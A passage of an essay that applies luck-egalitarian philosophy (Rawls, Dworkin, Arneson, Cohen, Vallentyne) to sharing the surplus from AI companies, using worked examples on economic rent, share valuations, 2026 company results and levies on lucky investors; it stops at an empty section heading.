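# Luck egalitarianism and the fair division of the surplus from AI

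## Luck egalitarianism and the question of AI wealth

Luck egalitarianism is the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. On this view, inequality that comes from people's own choices does not need correcting. Philosophers developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly with disability, inherited talent and family background in mind. It also bears on the newer, more practical question of how to share the wealth from artificial intelligence (AI). The companies that build AI systems produce wealth on a large scale, and people inside and outside those companies have drafted plans to share it, such as public shareholdings, yearly payments to citizens, new taxes and promises to give away very large profits. Legislators, board members or voters considering such a plan have to decide whether it is fair.

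It is hard to judge whether a plan for dividing the surplus from AI is fair, because it takes from some people and gives to others, and the people on both sides differ in many ways. Those who pay may include a founder who gambled years of work on an uncertain idea, an engineer with a rare gift for mathematics and an heir who never worked for the company. Those who receive may include a translator whose trade has collapsed and a retired banker who needs nothing. We have to know which of these differences matter. Luck egalitarians look mainly at whether a person's gain or loss came from choice or luck. Other philosophers look first at what people deserve, or at whether they acquired their property honestly.

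The sums at stake are large, though national statistics do not separate AI from the rest of the economy. In the third quarter of 2026, the pay and benefits of US employees came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income the economy generates, while corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) instead measures labour's share of output, which was 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since its series began in 1947. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, compares that with 63.9% in early 2000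 and adds that corporate profits rose by 9%, or $400.9 billion at an annual rate, in the second quarter of 2026 alone. AI can explain only part of this. The Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dated the start of the fall to 2001, long before today's AI companies existed, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Whatever AI's part in the fall, someone who lives on wages and owns no shares has no direct stake in the growing profits.

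### Rawls and the natural lottery

The modern discussion goes back to the American philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls compared each person's starting point in life to the result of two lotteries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Justice and Bad Luck*, a social lottery fixes the political, social and economic circumstances of a person's birth, and a natural lottery fixes their biological potential. Rawls argued that nobody can defend a favourable starting position by saying that they merited it, because nobody merits the result of a lottery.

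He used this against what he called the system of natural liberty, in which everyone has the same legal right to compete for every position and the best applicant wins. A gifted child of rich parents and a slow child of poor ones are equal before the law, yet the lotteries still shape how each ends up. A stricter standard, fair equality of opportunity, asks that people of similar ability have similar life chances. This addresses the social lottery but not the natural one. Knight (2013) explains in *Luck Egalitarianism* that Rawls responded by adding the difference principle, the rule that inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off group. People with valuable talents may profit from them, but on terms that also improve the position of those who did badly in the lotteries.

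Some of Rawls's readers found this an indirect remedy. The difference principle, taken as a test of outcomes, does not depend on how people became worst off, so someone who was born ill and someone who threw away a good start have the same claim. If the original complaint was that circumstances outside people's control settle their fates, a more direct remedy would be to reduce the influence of circumstance and let choice have its effect. This step leads to luck egalitarianism. Interpreters dispute whether Rawls himself was heading that way, and several deny it. Elizabeth Anderson, an opponent of the view, coined its name in a 1999 article arguing that egalitarians should care more about people standing as equals than about cancelling luck.

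### Brute luck, option luck, desert and entitlement

Ronald Dworkin, a legal and political philosopher, drew the central distinction between option luck and brute luck in a two-part article published in 1981. **Option luck** is how a deliberate gamble turns out, when the person should have anticipated the risk and could have declined it. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has good option luck. **Brute luck** is good or bad fortune that does not result from such a gamble. Someone who suddenly goes blind from a genetic condition has bad brute luck.

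Dworkin thought that only brute luck gives the loser a claim on other people. He considered it fair that a gambler risks a loss for the chance to win, while a person who prefers a safer life gives up that chance. If the state gave the winners' gains to the losers, nobody could choose the riskier life. Blindness is different because the life a blind person chose did not have to include facing that risk without help. As Knight spells out, losers of gambles have no claim provided that people's background resources were equal, so the rule does not straightforwardly cover a bet between a rich person and a desperate one.

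Insurance connects brute luck and option luck. Suppose two people go blind from the same condition, and both could earlier have bought insurance at a reasonable price, but only one did. The blindness is brute luck for both, but the uninsured person's greater poverty afterwards is option luck, because it reflects a decision not to insure. If insurance is unavailable or absurdly expensive, the loss remains at least partly brute luck. Many real cases mix the two, and these matter a good deal for AI fortunes.

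**Desert** is a claim to a reward because of something about the person, such as contribution or effort. A skilled, hard-working farmer deserves a good harvest, even in a year when frost destroys the crop. *Justice and Bad Luck* gives two examples to show that desert differs from responsibility. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades is responsible for his own death but does not deserve to die. A poor saint who stumbles on a gold nugget may deserve to be rich without being responsible for the find. Philosophers also disagree about whether desert depends on the value of what someone contributes or on how hard they try. The two views give very different answers about a person whose modest effort happened to produce something worth billions.

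**Entitlement** is a claim to a holding because the holder acquired it by just steps, whether or not they deserve it. A woman who inherits her aunt's house under a valid will is entitled to it, though she did nothing to earn it. Robert Nozick built a theory of justice on this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He accepted that luck may decide what people are entitled to, but denied that this weakens the entitlement. His theory is historical, meaning that whether a distribution is just depends on how it came about, not on its overall shape. Luck egalitarians also need some history, since they allow departures from equality that reflect people's choices. But while Nozick would ask whether the aunt owned the house and freely left it to her niece, a luck egalitarian would see the inheritance as good brute luck that other people did not have. The same disagreement arises if the niece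 inherits shares in an AI company instead of a house.

### What should people have equal amounts of?

Luck egalitarians agree that brute luck should not leave some people worse off than others, but Dworkin, Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen each proposed a different measure of how well off someone is.

Dworkin argued for equalizing **resources**. He rejected equal welfare because of people like his character Louis, who deliberately cultivates expensive tastes and would then need more money than everyone else to be equally satisfied. Dworkin found it implausible that society should pay for this. To explain what equal resources are, he imagined immigrants on a desert island who receive equal numbers of clamshells and use them to bid for everything there. The resulting division must pass what he called the envy test, which requires that nobody prefer someone else's bundle of goods to their own.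 The auction passes because anyone who wanted another person's bundle had the same means to bid for it.

According to the lecture notes *Dworkin on equality*, the point of the auction was that equal shares cannot be identified without a market. Dworkin did not mean that a real society should hold one. If the market keeps running, the result will fail the envy test, because bad luck leaves some people with less than others whatever they bid. Health and talent also cannot be transferred between people, so Dworkin proposed adjusting the resources that can be, and fixing the amount by a thought experiment about insurance. People with a given disability are due the cover that people would have bought if everyone had faced the same risk of being born with it. Dworkin treated a shortage of marketable talent in the same way.

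The aim, in Dworkin's terms, is a distribution that is "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) allows inequalities that arise because some people invest where others consume, live more cheaply, or take up more profitable work, but not those that come from natural ability. Dworkin later rejected the label "luck egalitarian", although most accounts of the view still begin with him.

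Arneson's measure is **opportunity for welfare**, where welfare means the satisfaction of a person's preferences. Louis's case is an objection to making people equally satisfied but not to giving them equal chances of satisfaction, since he had his chance and used it to acquire expensive tastes. Arneson requires that at some point in life each person faces a set of options as good as anyone else's, and that any later inequality comes from voluntary choice or from negligence for which the person is responsible. The options also have to be equivalent in practice. Two people offered the same list of retraining courses do not have equal opportunity if one of them, through no fault of their own, cannot follow the application form. Either they must be equally able to use their options, or the options must favour the less able person by enough to make up the difference, or they must themselves be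 responsible for the difference in ability.

Cohen's measure is **access to advantage**, the broadest of the three. *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (Cohen 1989) supports it with two medical cases. Tiny Tim cannot walk but has such a cheerful temperament that he will be happy anyway. Egalitarians would still give him a wheelchair, so opportunity for welfare cannot be all that matters. Another man can move his arms well but suffers severe pain afterwards unless he takes an expensive medicine. Egalitarians would pay for the medicine even though his ability to move is unimpaired, so resources cannot be all that matters either. Both men suffer a disadvantage for which they are not responsible. Someone who buys all his food at Fortnum's, the expensive London grocer, because he cannot be bothered to walk to the street market has no comparable claim. Cohen preferred "access" to "opportunity"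 because a weak or slow person may have the same opportunities as everyone else and still be less able to benefit from them.

Whether a plan is judged fair depends on the measure used. For example, a plan might pay every adult $1,000 a year out of AI profits. On Dworkin's measure, we must still ask whether the plan makes up for differences in health and earning power. On Arneson's, we ask whether people who have received the money have equally good prospects of living as they prefer. On Cohen's, we ask both questions and also whether anyone is exploited, meaning taken unfair advantage of, because Cohen thought egalitarians object to exploitation as fundamentally as they object to brute luck.

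Cohen holds that people should be equal in access to advantage as far as other values allow. These values include care for one's own family and privacy, which he illustrates with an official from a "Ministry of Equality" who calls to ask whether the householder is unusually happy today. A plan can therefore fall short of equality and still be the right one to adopt, so a judge should treat whether it is equal and whether to adopt it as separate questions.

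Luck egalitarians also disagree about where choice ends and luck begins. Dworkin drew the line where people draw it in ordinary life, when they take responsibility for what they decided and regret what merely happened to them. Arneson and Cohen left the question to the best philosophical account of free will. If that account leaves no room for responsibility, every inequality is a matter of luck, and Arneson accepted that his view would then amount to plain equality of welfare. A founder's decision to leave a safe job and start an AI company is clearly a choice by Dworkin's standard, but by Arneson and Cohen's it is one only if the best account of free will leaves room for responsibility.

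### Judging a plan step by step

A plan for dividing the surplus from AI can be assessed in steps. The first is to measure the surplus, which is the value a product creates beyond the cost of the resources used to make it, including a normal return on capital. Money needed for chips, electricity and salaries is not available to divide. The second is to separate the part of the surplus that reflects gambles people knowingly took from the part that reflects talent, timing or an accident of birth. The third is to weigh the claims of particular people, including what the builders deserve, what the owners are entitled to, and what is owed to those whose writing, research and data went into the systems. Whatever remains after these claims needs a rule for dividing it, perhaps equal shares or priority for the worst off. The rule must also specify who is included, since an equal share for each American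 and an equal share for each human being are very different sums. It is not much use testing current proposals for public stakes, dividends, taxes and windfall pledges until these questions are answered, because two people who disagree about a proposal may really disagree about one of the earlier steps.

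## Measuring the surplus to be divided

People who want to share "the surplus from AI" may mean at least five things: the benefit to users, the profit in a company's accounts, the economic rent, the value of the company's shares, or the growth of national income. These can differ in size by a factor of ten or more, and a scheme can divide only some of them.

In an invented example covering one year, users value an AI service at $100 billion, meaning that they would pay up to that much rather than go without it, but they pay $40 billion. The company spends $18 billion on labour, chips and power. Its investors could have earned $6 billion by putting their money into something equally risky, so they need at least that much to keep it in the company. This $6 billion is the normal return on capital.

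Users pay 40 for something worth 100 to them, so their surplus is 60. The company's accounting profit is its revenue of 40 minus its costs of 18, or 22. This includes the normal return of 6, which accountants do not treat as a cost. **Economic rent** is the part of a payment above what was needed to get the work or capital supplied. Here it is 22 minus 6, or 16. The total surplus is 76, the users' 60 plus the rent of 16.

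The other two meanings need extra assumptions. If investors expect a profit of 22 every year and want a return of 10%, they will pay 220 for the whole company. National income grows by about 16 if the workers, equipment and capital would have earned the same 24 elsewhere. National income includes almost none of the users' 60, because national accounts record what people pay, not what they would have been willing to pay.

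| Meaning of "surplus" | Size in the example | What a scheme could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Users' benefit | 60 | Nothing directly, since users already have it and it is not money. Lower prices and free access increase it. |
| Accounting profit | 22 | Take part of it. Taking more than 16 leaves investors with less than they need to continue. |
| Economic rent | 16 | Take any part of it without driving the investment away, if someone can measure it. |
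| Share value | 220 | Hand out shares. Cash comes later, from dividends or from selling the shares to someone else. |
| Growth in national income | 16 | Tax it along with all other income, since nobody can say exactly which part came from AI. |

The rent of 16 is the natural thing to divide, but its size depends on competition. If rivals force the price down from 40 to 24, the company just covers its costs and the normal return, so the rent is zero and the users' surplus is 76. The total surplus is unchanged, but there is no longer a fund to share. People gain in proportion to how much they use the service, so a large law firm gains more than an unemployed translator. Nayebi (2026) makes the same point about policy in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, arguing that opening up concentrated AI markets may be fairer but can shrink the pool that governments could share. Some of this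 is already happening. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lost about $600 million in revenue to price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Authors also differ in what they mean by "rent". Nayebi uses "AI rents" for all the capital income that AI generates, including the normal return. In the example, this would come to 22.

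### Telling rent from pay for risk

The normal return is easy to specify in an example but hard to measure in a real company. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, define it as the risk-adjusted return required to induce a particular investment. Any return above that is rent. The investment would have gone ahead without the rent, so taking it away should not change what investors do. But they point out that a high return on a risky investment may be compensation for bearing the risk rather than rent.

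Suppose investors put 50 into each of four AI companies. They expect three to fail completely, and they could have earned 5% on a safe investment. To do as well on average, they need 210 back from the one that succeeds, which is the 200 they put in plus 5%. At that return they receive no rent across the four companies, although the successful one, viewed alone, turned 50 into 210 and appears to have yielded an enormous rent. If a scheme took most of the gain from the successful company and left the investors with the losses from the other three, they would have no reason to fund more such companies.

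So the whole 16 in the example is rent only if the 6 already includes compensation for the risk of failure. If investors needed 15 in a good year to make up for the bad ones, the rent is 7.

Rent can also be recorded as a cost. If the chip maker charges the AI company 3 more than it needed to supply the chips, that 3 is rent, though the AI company records it as an expense. Similarly, half of an engineer's salary is rent if the engineer would have done the job for half as much. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, examines OpenAI's 2025 accounts. OpenAI made a loss, with revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, but close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, which also owns part of OpenAI. We cannot tell from this how much of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was rent, but a scheme that covers only the companies that make AI models may have nothing to share while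 their suppliers make large profits.

### Who captured the gains from earlier innovations

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming kept about 2.2% of the value of new technology over the whole postwar period, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Who Gains from Innovation?* Consumers got most of the rest. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he also estimated the share for major industries and again found that innovators keep only a tiny fraction.

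The 2.2% combines an estimate that innovators capture about 7% of the benefit at first with an estimate of how fast their profits then shrink. For example, an invention might give the same benefit every year forever, while the innovator's profit starts at 7% of that benefit and shrinks by 11% a year. If we discount the future at 5% a year, the innovator ends up with 2.2% of the total.

In the invented example, the company keeps 16 out of 76, or 21%. A company with a strong lead might keep that share for a year, but on Nordhaus's evidence it would be unusual to sustain it. His figure is an average over decades of very different innovations, though, and AI companies could do better than average if only a few of them can afford to build the best models. The figure is a reason to doubt a plan that relies on very high AI profits lasting for decades, but it doesn't rule out such profits.

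### What users gain from generative AI

The best evidence on users' benefit comes from surveys by economists at Stanford and elsewhere. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 2,000 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, for a sum picked at random for each person from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They estimated that the average user would need $124.50. Someone who gives up a paid tool also saves the subscription, so this measures benefit beyond the price, like the 60 in the example. Multiplying by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, estimates $183 billion for July 2026. The growth since March came from new users, as the value per user fell slightly.

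Most of the benefit goes to a minority of users who value AI highly. Half of the users in March would have given up AI for a month for about $11, while 12% of respondents refused even $500. If every user valued it at $11 a month, the total would be about $16 billion a year instead of $172 billion. Frequent users and people who use AI at work valued it more, while income made only a small difference. The estimate also leaves out the 44% of adults under 65 who did not use generative AI.

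These are answers to a hypothetical question, and people may behave differently when offered real money. The $500 limit probably makes the estimate too low. But Ruan (2026) warns in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that AI systems can create or strengthen the wants they satisfy. Someone who would demand $500 to give up a chatbot may benefit from it enormously or may have come to depend on it, and the survey does not distinguish these cases.

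The share of the gains that goes to users is harder to estimate. Collis, a co-author of the Stanford paper, put it at about 93% for 2024 by comparing $97 billion of consumer benefit with about $7 billion of American revenue. This counts all revenue as the companies' gain, although they have to pay their costs out of it. The 2026 paper compares its $172 billion of consumer benefit with revenue of $14.2 billion, but the revenue figure was a forecast for 2025 and excluded sales to businesses. Anthropic alone took in more than that in the third quarter of 2026. Much of the new revenue comes from businesses around the world, and a survey of American individuals does not measure what those businesses gain. Users probably still get most of the surplus, but nobody has a good current estimate of their share.

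### What AI companies earned in 2026

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. OpenAI's revenue rose by almost half to $10 billion, but its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). For every 40 of revenue, the amount in the invented example, Anthropic had operating costs of about 41 and OpenAI about 84, compared with 18 in the example.

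These results depend on which costs are counted. Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating profit of $2.46 billion, which leaves out pay in shares and $1.96 billion for matching its employees' charitable donations. Pay in shares is pay for work, so it is a cost of making the product, but the donations are arguably a way of spending the surplus. If we add back only the donations, Anthropic made about $1.4 billion before any normal return to its investors. OpenAI's figure of $10.9 billion also leaves out pay in shares, which cost another $2.6 billion (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026).

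The net loss is even less useful as a measure of surplus. Anthropic's was $23.3 billion, of which $21.9 billion came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to 财经网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). Convertible notes are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the company becomes more valuable, so do the notes, and accountants record the increase as a loss to the company. The loss was so large because investors had become more optimistic.

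On these figures, neither company had much rent to share in that quarter, and OpenAI had none. That could change, because AI companies spend money on training a model before they earn anything from it, so a fast-growing company can lose money for years and still turn out to have been very profitable. OpenAI's operating loss fell from about $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue between the second and third quarters. But *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) describes the company as still far from profitable, and Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing. Anthropic will have to pay those bills before that part of the business produces any surplus.

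### AI in the national accounts

Growth in national income could in principle capture gains that company accounts miss, such as higher profits at firms that use AI. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) describes economists' disagreement about how large these gains will be. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* reports an estimate by Daron Acemoglu of MIT that AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, by less than 0.66% over ten years. His estimate depends on which tasks AI can do and how much of the economy they make up, and AI can do far more now than when he first made it in 2024. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford expects massive gains. But even strong growth is hard to credit to AI, because it may come from spending on data centres, as The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* points out. A data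 centre adds to national output when a company builds it, whether or not it earns back its cost.

In Nayebi's model, AI would have to be roughly five to seven times as productive as existing automation at the tasks machines can do to fund payments to everyone totaling 11% of national output. If the public's share of AI capital income rose from about 15% to 33%, 3.2 times would be enough. The model is a stress test rather than a forecast because it assumes that AI creates no new jobs or tasks.

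### Compared with what?

Every measure of the surplus from AI compares a world that has AI with some alternative. Ruan defines value as a counterfactual contribution, the difference something makes compared with what would have happened without it. Anyone measuring AI's contribution therefore has to state what they assume would have happened without AI.

The surplus of 76 in the example is the gain over having no such service. Suppose that without this company a rival would have offered something slightly worse, leaving users with a surplus of 45 and the rival with a rent of 10. The world would have had 55 anyway, so the company adds only 21. Some evidence suggests that real AI services are close substitutes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued their tools. If one of them disappeared, most users would probably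 lose far less than $124.50 a month.

A world without AI is the right baseline for measuring how much better off AI has made society. The right baseline for measuring a particular company's contribution is a world in which its rivals carried on without it, so a company that takes credit for all the benefits of AI is using the wrong one.

The survey asks each person to imagine giving up AI while everyone else keeps it. A student might demand a lot of money to do this because other students would still have AI, but demand much less if the whole class gave it up. Adding up individual answers can therefore overstate what people would lose if everyone gave up AI.

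### Should losses come off first?

Using a baseline without AI also means counting the losses of people whom AI has made worse off. Suppose that in the example translators lose 7 a year because their customers switch to the AI service, and writers and illustrators lose 3 because it competes with them after training on their work. The users' surplus of 60 includes money they no longer pay to translators, so some of their gain is the translators' loss. Subtracting the losses of both groups reduces the net gain to society from 76 to 66.

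This doesn't mean that the first 10 of the company's 16 should go to the losers. A follower of Nozick would say that translators never had a right to their customers, so the company owes them nothing for winning those customers. But if the company used the writers' work without a right to it, the 3 is a debt and should be counted as a cost, like chips and power, which leaves only 13 to share.

Luck egalitarians can support compensation without finding that anyone did wrong, but they care about how badly off people are, not how much they have lost. A lawyer who loses a third of a very high income may still be better off than most people, while a translator who loses the same fraction may be poor. On this view, it makes more sense to count these losses when dividing the surplus than to deduct them beforehand. Doing both would pay the same people twice. The company does not have to provide all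 the money. Users gained 60 in the example, partly at the translators' expense, and ordinary taxes on users could fund some of the compensation.

The size of the losses is uncertain. Ruan reviews studies that disagree. One found only small effects on earnings and hours in the first years of chatbot use, while another found that AI adoption reduced employment across local labour markets in the United States. Lost wages are also only part of the harm, because work gives people status, company and a structure to the day.

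### A share price is a forecast

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), it priced them at $83, and they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. The company's value fell from $2.01 trillion to about $1.75 trillion in an afternoon. That $260 billion drop is larger than Nguyen's estimate of what American users gain from generative AI in a year. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, reports the same closing price but a total value of $1.3 trillion, presumably because the two totals count different sets of shares.

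A share price can change this quickly because it depends on what buyers expect the company to earn in future. The company in the example makes a profit of 22 this year. It is worth 220 if investors expect the same profit every year, 440 if they expect profits to grow by 5% a year, and 110 if they expect profits to shrink by 10% a year.

The expectations built into a valuation can be very demanding. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion before it listed. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that this valuation required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and gross margins of 40% to 50% (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers). That revenue is five to seven times the company's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. PitchBook found that if margins fell below 35%, the company would be worth 70% to 81% less.

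Nordhaus drew a similar lesson from the internet boom of the late 1990s. He imagined a jump in productivity that at first added about $75 billion a year to the social surplus. If companies could keep 90% of the gains, their shares would rise by about $6 trillion, close to their actual rise between 1995 and 2000. But he estimated that innovators keep about 2%, and from 2000 the shares collapsed.

A plan that treats share value as cash can lead a government to promise payments it can't make. It may also rely on the government selling a large holding at the market price, even though that price comes from trading in only a small part of the company. Anthropic, for example, offered 980 million shares, at most about 7% of the total. A government that tried to sell a fifth of the company at once would have to accept a lower price.

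It is also easy to count the same money twice, because the 220 in the example is what the future profits are worth today. If a government takes half the shares and also collects the whole rent of 16 a year in tax, the profit falls to 6, the company is worth 60, and the government's half is worth 30 instead of 110.

Taxing the rent later can also take money from the wrong people. Suppose the founders sell the whole company to a pension fund for 220. The fund then earns 22 a year, which is only a normal 10% return on what it paid. The founders have already received the value of the future rent, 160, in the sale price. If the tax begins after the sale, the pension savers lose 160 and the founders lose nothing. To share the founders' good fortune, a scheme has to tax the sale or take its share before they sell.

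## Separating luck from choice in AI fortunes

The founders in the last example sold their company for 220, of which 160 was the value of rent it had yet to earn. Luck egalitarians would ask how the founders came to own such a valuable company. If they took a risk that other people could have taken but turned down, their gain is mostly option luck. If they happened to finish the right degree at the right university in the right year, much of it is brute luck. Most AI fortunes contain some of each, so anyone who wants to share only the gains from brute luck needs a way to separate the two.

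### Tests for brute and option luck

Under Dworkin's definition, a result is option luck if the person should have anticipated the risk and could have declined it. Later philosophers added a third condition, that the person could influence the result. It also matters whether other people had the same chance, because Dworkin assumed that gamblers start out as equals.

Foresight matters because people can choose freely without knowing what they are choosing. Vallentyne (2002), in *Brute Luck, Option Luck, and Equality of Initial Opportunities*, imagines that Smith and Jones each pick one of two options, reasonably believing that either will give them 60. Smith gets 100 and Jones gets nothing. Neither accepted a gamble between 100 and nothing, so Vallentyne treats Smith's extra 40 and Jones's shortfall of 60 as brute luck. If they share this luck equally, Smith gives Jones 50 and each ends up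 with 50.

It can be hard to judge whether someone could decline a risk. In another of Vallentyne's cases, two travellers in a storm can stop or go on, and they know that lightning is equally likely to strike them either way. Both stop, and lightning strikes one of them. They made an informed choice, but neither option would have reduced the risk, so the injury is brute luck. A person could avoid most lightning by lying flat on the ground all the time, but we can't reasonably expect anyone to live like that.

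Sometimes we can reasonably expect people to take a risk. In 2001, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen described a choice between a certain 100 and a gamble with a 5% chance of 100 and a 95% chance of 200. Any sensible person takes the gamble, since it cannot leave them worse off. Knight, in *An Argument for All-Luck Egalitarianism*, imagines two people who take it, one ending up with 200 and the other with 100. This is option luck by Dworkin's definition, but his reasons for leaving gamblers' results alone don't apply, because neither person took a risk that the other avoided and neither needed any taste for risk. Knight concludes that egalitarians should object to the inequality.

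People's choices can influence outcomes to different degrees. A farmer might choose between a 75% chance of losing the crop to cold and a 70% chance of losing it to flooding. *Justice and Bad Luck* treats a loss in this case as mostly brute luck, because the choice barely changed the farmer's prospects. Vallentyne accepts that the difference between brute and option luck is one of degree but doubts that there is a plausible way to measure it. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* (Vallentyne 2010) still describes partial responsibility as an idea that needs more work. If a government declares that 60% of a founder's gain is brute luck, that figure is a judgment rather than a measurement.

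Access matters because Dworkin's case for letting gamblers keep their winnings assumes that cautious people turned down the same gamble. Someone who was never offered the gamble didn't give up a chance of winning in exchange for safety.

### How much should follow from a choice?

Even when someone clearly chose a risk, we still have to decide what they should gain or lose by it. Serena Olsaretti argues in *Responsibility and the Consequences of Choice* (2009) that every theory of justice needs a "principle of stakes", an account of what consequences choices should have. Elford explains that the question of stakes is separate from the question of what makes an inequality fair. An engineer who joins a start-up may be fully responsible for that choice, but it doesn't follow that her reward should be a thousand times her old salary rather than ten times.

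The same question arises about losses. Marc Fleurbaey thinks that justice requires us to help a motorcyclist who knowingly rides without a helmet and is seriously injured. A follower of Dworkin would call this help charity, since a duty of justice would make other people pay for the rider's preference. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013), T. M. Scanlon discusses people who sign a waiver without reading it carefully. He allows that the stakes may affect whether the signature makes the outcome legitimate.

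Vallentyne argues that the payoffs people would receive without taxes have no special moral standing, so people need not simply get whatever the market gives them for their choices. In his example, exploring for water brings 10 with a probability of 80% and nothing otherwise, while staying at home brings 7 for certain. Exploring is worth 8 on average, but if people dislike risk enough, nobody explores and everyone gets 7. If the government announces that it will take 2 from each successful explorer and give 8 to each unsuccessful one, everybody explores and ends up with 8. Everyone is then better off than with 7, and people still get what the rules promised them for their choices.

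### An offer open to a hundred people

Suppose a hundred investors each receive an exclusive offer to invest in a different AI start-up. Each pays 1 for a 2% chance of receiving 100. Each offer pays back 2 on average, an expected profit of 1. Two of the investors win.

The difference between the two winners and the 98 losers is option luck, since all of them knew the odds, could have refused and had equally good offers. But people outside the group were never offered the investment. If the start-ups had sold to the highest bidder, outsiders would have bid the price up from 1 towards 2, and the favourable odds would have disappeared. Every investor, including the losers, therefore received an advantage worth 1 by being one of the hundred. That advantage is brute luck, unless the investors got in by doing something that others could also have done. If each of them spent 0.4 on research that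 anyone could have done, only 0.6 is brute luck.

A government could recover the advantage of access with a 50% levy on winnings, which takes 50 from each winner. A stake of 1 then buys a 2% chance of 50, so the gamble is actuarially fair, meaning that people get back on average exactly what they put in. Alternatively, it could charge a levy *ex ante*, before anyone knows the results, by taking 1 from each investor for the right to take part. Knight would go further and correct for option luck too, because he thinks people are due the expected results of their choices. With the advantage of access removed, the expected gain is zero, so his view would leave each of the hundred investors with no gain or loss.

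| Scheme | Net result for each of the 2 winners | Net result for each of the 98 losers | Raised for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | +99 | −1 | 0 |
| 50% levy on winnings | +49 | −1 | 100 |
| Levy of 1 from each investor beforehand | +98 | −2 | 100 |
| Full correction for luck | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The last three schemes raise the same amount, the total value of access to the offers. They differ only in how they spread gains and losses among the investors.

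The levy on winnings treats half of each prize as the result of favourable odds. It is easy to collect, because the people who owe it have the money, but it makes the public share the risk. If the start-ups succeed or fail independently, there is about a 13% chance that none of them succeeds and the government collects nothing.

The ex ante levy treats the offer as the good luck, so an investor who has lost everything owes as much as one who has won 100. Vallentyne considers a similar objection to his own view, which equalizes people's prospects at the start of life. If one group has a 99% chance of a wonderful life and another has a 1% chance, the unlucky members of the first group seem to owe compensation to the lucky members of the second. He admits this is troubling, but replies that when people dislike risk, the best scheme will usually collect from those who did well. In the example,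 cautious investors would prefer the levy on winnings, because it costs them the same on average and leaves them with 1 more if they lose.

Both levies require the government to know the odds. If the true chance of success was 1%, the offer was already fair, and the 50% levy turns it into a losing bet. If the chance was 4%, fair odds would require a levy of 75%. Exactly fair odds would also drive away investors who need a normal return. If they need 5%, the levy on winnings can be at most 47.5%.

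It also matters when the government announces the levy. Vallentyne allows the government to depart from the rules in force when people chose, to correct for brute luck, but it must treat people with the same brute luck alike. On this principle, the government could collect 1 from each of the hundred investors even after the results are known, but a surprise levy on the two winners alone would be unfair.

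### Founders, employees and investors

The founders of an AI company could have declined the risk, and they have more influence over the result than almost anyone else. It is less clear how much they could foresee. Anthropic's founders started the company in 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT showed how many people wanted to use a chatbot. They expected AI to be important, but it is hard to believe they were counting on a company worth $1.75 trillion by the end of 2026.

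Founders also differ in what they stand to lose. A well-known researcher who can return to a highly paid job if the company fails faces something close to Lippert-Rasmussen's gamble between 100 and 200, while someone who borrows against the family home takes a real gamble. If both make the same fortune, more of the second founder's is due to option luck, even though both may say they risked everything.

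Some founders lose because they behave better than their rivals. *Justice and Bad Luck* describes two people who each do best by exploiting the other. One declines, knowing the danger, and the other takes advantage. The loser took a calculated risk, so by Dworkin's definition this is bad option luck, but the resulting inequality still seems unjust. An AI company is in a similar position if it delays a product to test its safety and loses its customers to a competitor that doesn't.

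For early employees, the important question is what they gave up for their shares. Suppose an engineer turns down a job paying $300,000 and takes one paying $200,000 plus shares worth about $100,000 on a fair estimate. The shares rise to $5 million. She paid for a gamble and would have been $100,000 poorer if it had failed, so much of her gain is option luck. A colleague who receives $300,000 in cash and the same shares as a bonus has given up nothing, so her gain is more like the private offer to the hundred investors. A cleaner who works in the same building for an outside contractor was probably never offered shares. None of the three has much influence over the share price.

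Venture investors, who buy stakes in young companies, are the closest match to the hundred investors. A successful one may have spotted a good company when others did not, but may also have known the founder at college. Managers of venture funds typically invest other people's money and keep about a fifth of the profits, without paying a fifth of the losses. Their gains partly reward judgment, but their clients bear most of the risk.

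### Chip makers and owners of index funds

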